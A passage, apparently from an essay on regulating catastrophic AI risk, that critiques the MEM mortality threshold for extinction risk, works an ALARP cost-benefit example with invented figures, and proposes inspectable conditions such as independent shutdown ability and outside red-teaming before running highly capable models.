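MEM sets a limit for extinction risk, but the limit is far too high. A machine with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing everyone would be acceptable, because it would expose each person to exactly the risk that MEM allows, even though the expected toll would be 80,000 deaths a year. MEM would also allow an event that kills a million people, chosen at random from the whole world, about once every 12 years. Adjusting MEM for large accidents, as the Swiss railway's aversion factor would, lowers the extinction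 limit to about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year, but that factor was meant for train crashes, which don't show how much worse extinction is. MEM has no background rate for a seizure of power or a loss of control.

The tolerability bands need a probability too, but the ALARP duty can sometimes work with a very rough one. Suppose a month-long blackout would do 100 billion euros of harm, and a safeguard against it costs 10 million euros a year. With a disproportion factor of 10, the safeguard is compulsory if it lowers the yearly probability of a blackout by at least 1 in 100,000. If experts' estimates of the reduction range from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100, they can disagree by a factor of 500 and still agree that the developer must pay for it. (All these figures except the factor are invented.)

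This approach fails when the harm has no sensible price. If preventing the permanent loss of democracy is worth almost any sum, almost every safeguard is compulsory, including not building the model. HSE accepts that society finds some risks unacceptable, "however small the likelihood", because the consequences are too extreme. Jackson and colleagues note that international bans on chemical and biological weapons rest on a similar view. But an authority cannot prohibit every technology that could conceivably lead to disaster, because that would rule out almost all technology.

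A regulator could base a prohibition on conditions that inspectors can check. For example, it could forbid a company to run a model above a certain capability threshold unless independent staff can shut the model down, no single failure can disable the safeguards, and an outside team has tried to defeat them. A company that met these conditions would still have to keep looking for reasonably practicable improvements. Nobody would know whether the remaining risk was 10⁻⁸, but inspectors could tell whether the company had met the conditions and stop it from running the model if it had not.
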